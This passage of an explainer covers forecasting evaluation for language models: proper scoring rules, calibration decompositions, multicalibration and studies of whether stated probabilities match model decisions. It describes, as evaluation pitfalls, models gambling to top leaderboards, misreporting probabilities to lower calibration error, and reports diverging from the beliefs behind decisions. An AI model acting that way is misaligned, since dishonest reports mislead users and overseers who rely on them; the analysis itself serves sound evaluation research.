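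A valid score can also produce a misleading leaderboard if the questions depend on one another. Suppose the answers to all the questions depend on one election with two equally likely winners. An honest model gives every answer a probability of 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25 whoever wins. A model that picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain has an error of either 0 or 1. Its average error is higher, at 0.5, but it tops the leaderboard half the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that forecasting benchmarks can reward this kind of gambling.

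### Why calibration error is a poor target

In the table of news forecasts, the constant forecast has by far the lowest calibration error, although it carries no information about which events will happen. Training a model to minimize calibration error alone would reward it for ignoring the question and reporting the base rate. Paleka and colleagues similarly warn that calibration can penalize useful forecasting.

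Calibration error also fails to reward honesty on individual questions. Suppose a model has given ten events a probability of 70%, and six of them happened. The model is now certain that an eleventh event will happen. If it honestly reports 100%, the calibration error over all eleven events is 0.09. If it reports 70% again, seven of the eleven events given 70% will have happened, and the error falls to 0.06. The model gains by using a false report to compensate for earlier mistakes. A strictly proper reward creates no such incentive, because the reward for each report depends only on that report and its own outcome.

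Calibration is still worth measuring, as one component of a strictly proper score. Let r be a report, f the frequency of the event among all cases with that report, and b its frequency among all cases. For those that share the report r, the average quadratic loss is (r − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaging over all reports gives

average loss = average of (r − f)² + b(1 − b) − average of (f − b)².

The first term measures miscalibration. The second depends only on how common the event is. The third measures informativeness, meaning how well the reports separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is not. Allan Murphy published this kind of split in 1973 and called the three parts reliability, uncertainty and resolution.

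The next table applies it to three models that forecast expensive repairs. The second and third both see the inspection results, but the third exaggerates them.

| Reports | Miscalibration | Informativeness | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| 0 or 0.7 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.195 |

The exaggerating model is the only one that fails a calibration test, yet its forecasts have a lower loss than the constant forecast. Replacing each 0 with 0.1 and each 0.7 with 0.5 removes its miscalibration, but no relabeling can make the constant forecast informative.

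Every strictly proper score splits in the same way. The miscalibration term is how much the average loss would fall if we replaced each report with the frequency f. The informativeness term is the Bayes risk at the base rate minus the average Bayes risk at the frequencies f. This term is positive whenever the frequencies differ, because mixing different beliefs raises the Bayes risk. Under the logarithmic loss, it is the average amount by which the reports reduce entropy.

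Turtel and colleagues used a related method that divides the improvement in squared error into the parts due to less bias, more information and less random noise. They estimate that the model trained on the quadratic reward improved mostly through more information, while a comparatively large part of the other model's improvement came from less noise. This difference held across the three seeds, and it matters to users because averaging several forecasts can reduce noise but can't supply missing information.

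### Features that a calibration test can check

Calibration can also be defined for features other than probabilities. A model that reports a feature is calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same report, the distribution of outcomes has the reported value of that feature. For example, the outcomes of all cases with a reported median of 3 should have a median of 3.

A model that knows the true distribution in every case should pass any reasonable test. In *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration*, Noarov and Roth (2023) call a feature *sensible for calibration* if such a model always passes. They prove that, under mild conditions, a continuous single-number feature is sensible for calibration if and only if it is elicitable.

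The test can give the wrong result when models report a variance. Suppose repairs at one factory cost 1 or 3 with equal probability, and repairs at another cost 9 or 11 with equal probability. Both distributions have a variance of 1, so a perfect model reports 1 for every machine. The evaluator then pools all the cases with that report. If each factory supplies half of them, the pooled costs are 1, 3, 9 and 11 in equal shares, with a variance of 17. The perfect model therefore fails the test, while a model that reports 17 for every machine passes it, even though 17 is wrong for both factories.

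The test is also unstable. If the perfect model changed its report for the second factory from 1 to 1.001, the evaluator would check the factories separately and find almost no error.

The proof generalizes this example, using the fact that pooling cases mixes their distributions. If a feature's level sets are not convex, a data set with just two kinds of case can make the perfect model fail. If the level sets are convex and the feature is continuous, pooling preserves the feature's value, so the perfect model passes. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues connects convex level sets to elicitability.

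Noarov and Roth also give a method for correcting a model's reports of elicitable features. It aims at *multicalibration*, or calibration within every group on a chosen list, such as the machines in each factory. The developer averages the feature's identification function over the cases in one group that share a report. An average far from zero means the report is too high or too low. The developer corrects the report where the error matters most and repeats this. Each correction lowers the average of a loss that elicits the feature, and this average has a minimum, so the process ends after a limited number of corrections.

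An evaluator can check the variance by checking it together with the mean. At the two factories, the perfect model reports a variance of 1 for every machine, but a mean of 2 for some and 10 for the others. If the evaluator pools only cases with the same reported mean and the same reported variance, the two factories stay separate and the model passes. Noarov and Roth extend this, under some technical assumptions, to any feature that is conditionally elicitable given an elicitable one. Their method alternates between the two features, correcting each among cases that share the same report of the other. It works for a feature paired with its Bayes risk, and therefore for a quantile and expected shortfall.

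Conditional elicitability is thus more useful for checking reports than for rewarding them. For example, an evaluator can check whether reports of the mean and the third central moment are jointly calibrated, although no well-behaved smooth loss elicits that pair.

### Calibration for discrete answers

Noarov and Roth's theorem covers continuous features, but many reports are choices from a short list. Suppose a model issues a low, medium or high alert depending on whether the mean repair cost is below 3, between 3 and 6, or above 6. A wrong alert doesn't show whether the model was nearly right, so a small calibration error is hard to define.

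*Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana, 2026) solves part of this problem by having the model predict a smooth feature, which is then converted into the discrete answer. For the alerts, the smooth feature could be the mean cost. The paper shows how to construct a smooth single-number feature whenever the discrete one is *strongly orderable*. A discrete feature is strongly orderable if its answers can be arranged in a sequence so that a flat boundary separates each pair of neighbors in the space of beliefs, and these boundaries stay some distance apart. The alerts meet this condition. The most likely of three costs does not, because the boundaries between its three regions meet at the belief that gives each cost a probability of one third.

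Let ε be the average calibration error of the smooth predictions, and let D be a limit on how much the smooth feature's true value varies among cases with the same discrete answer. For any distance t, the share of cases with a miscalibrated discrete answer is at most

(share of predictions within t of a boundary) + (ε + D)/t.

The bound can be useless when predictions lie close to a boundary. If a model predicts a mean cost of 2.99 for a set of machines whose mean cost is 3.01, its error is only 0.02, but every one of these alerts is wrong. Finocchiaro and colleagues also warn that an evaluator can make calibration error look low by choosing a very smooth feature to measure.

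### Accuracy and honesty

All of these checks compare reports with outcomes, so they test accuracy. They don't test honesty, which is whether a report matches the belief that guides the model's choices. Suppose a model tells a technician that the pump has failed with probability 0.6 but orders parts as if the probability were 0.9. If pumps in such cases have failed 60% of the time, the report is accurate but not honest. A report of 0.9 would be honest but overconfident.

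*AlphaBet* makes a similar-sounding distinction between an *information gap*, which arises when a model hasn't gathered all the available evidence, and a *reporting gap*, which is the difference between the model's forecast and the best forecast given the evidence it has. But a reporting gap can arise because the model misjudged the evidence or because it misstated its judgment, and outcomes alone don't show which.

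One way to look for the belief behind a model's report is to compare the report with the model's decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 separate questions about each case. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a rougher judgment of likelihood, and thirteen for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

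They then fitted a deliberately simple statistical model in which a single hidden number for each case, interpreted as the language model's degree of belief, influences all 16 answers. The statistical model assumes that a higher degree of belief makes each decision to act more likely, and that the answers are independent of one another once the hidden number is fixed. If a language model's answers had no common basis, this number would predict them poorly.

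Smolin and Wilder inferred the number representing a model's belief from some of its answers and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, it ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% by chance. When they inferred the belief from the stated probability alone, more than 90% of this predictive power above chance remained for the best models. For example, if all the other answers together ranked 90% of pairs correctly, a stated probability that ranked 87% correctly would keep 93% of the predictive power. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much less informative about their decisions.

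A model's reports can rank cases correctly without matching its degrees of belief. For example, a model that always reported half of its degree of belief would rank the cases just as well. Smolin and Wilder therefore also checked at what degree of belief the models started to act. They described the same decision in three ways: as a rule to act above a probability of 20%, as a choice in which a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. All three descriptions imply the same threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show in detail, came closest to the correct thresholds, while weaker models often required a higher degree of belief to place a bet.

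A model's belief can also change as it reasons. In tests on two of the models, about half of the variation in the probabilities stated for the same case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. A probability stated in one conversation is therefore imperfect evidence of the belief behind a decision in another.

The study covers single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and the decisions had no real consequences. It shows that one number can predict a model's answers, but not that this number guides the model in other settings. A model that answered all 16 questions as if it held a false belief would look just as coherent as an honest one.

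Small models often fail even this kind of test. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on cases from 20 data sets. They first gave each model only the evidence, asked for the probability of an event, and averaged five answers. In a new conversation, they presented the same evidence with the penalty for each kind of mistake, and asked for a probability and a decision. In one example, the penalty is 100 for supporting a student needlessly and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

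This design separates two errors. A model may change its probability when only the costs have changed, or it may make a decision that doesn't follow from the probability it just stated. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Mentioning the costs also shifted their probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, after an adjustment for random variation between answers.

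Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that combined each model's own earlier probability with the decision it implied. For models trained to answer directly, the shift in probabilities fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Three of the larger models, trained to write out the calculation, contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions when the problem had a familiar format. Before this training, they had contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions when prompted to reason step by step.

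The training never used the outcomes, so it could not make the probabilities more accurate. A model that says 5% when the student's real risk is 40%, and therefore withholds support, is coherent. Coherence is also weaker evidence of honesty after developers have trained for it, since a model may have learned to make its reports and decisions agree only in the format of the training examples. Decisions in unfamiliar formats are a better test. When the costs came in a form that the training had left out, the models trained to answer directly still contradicted their stated probabilities in 16% to 43% of decisions.
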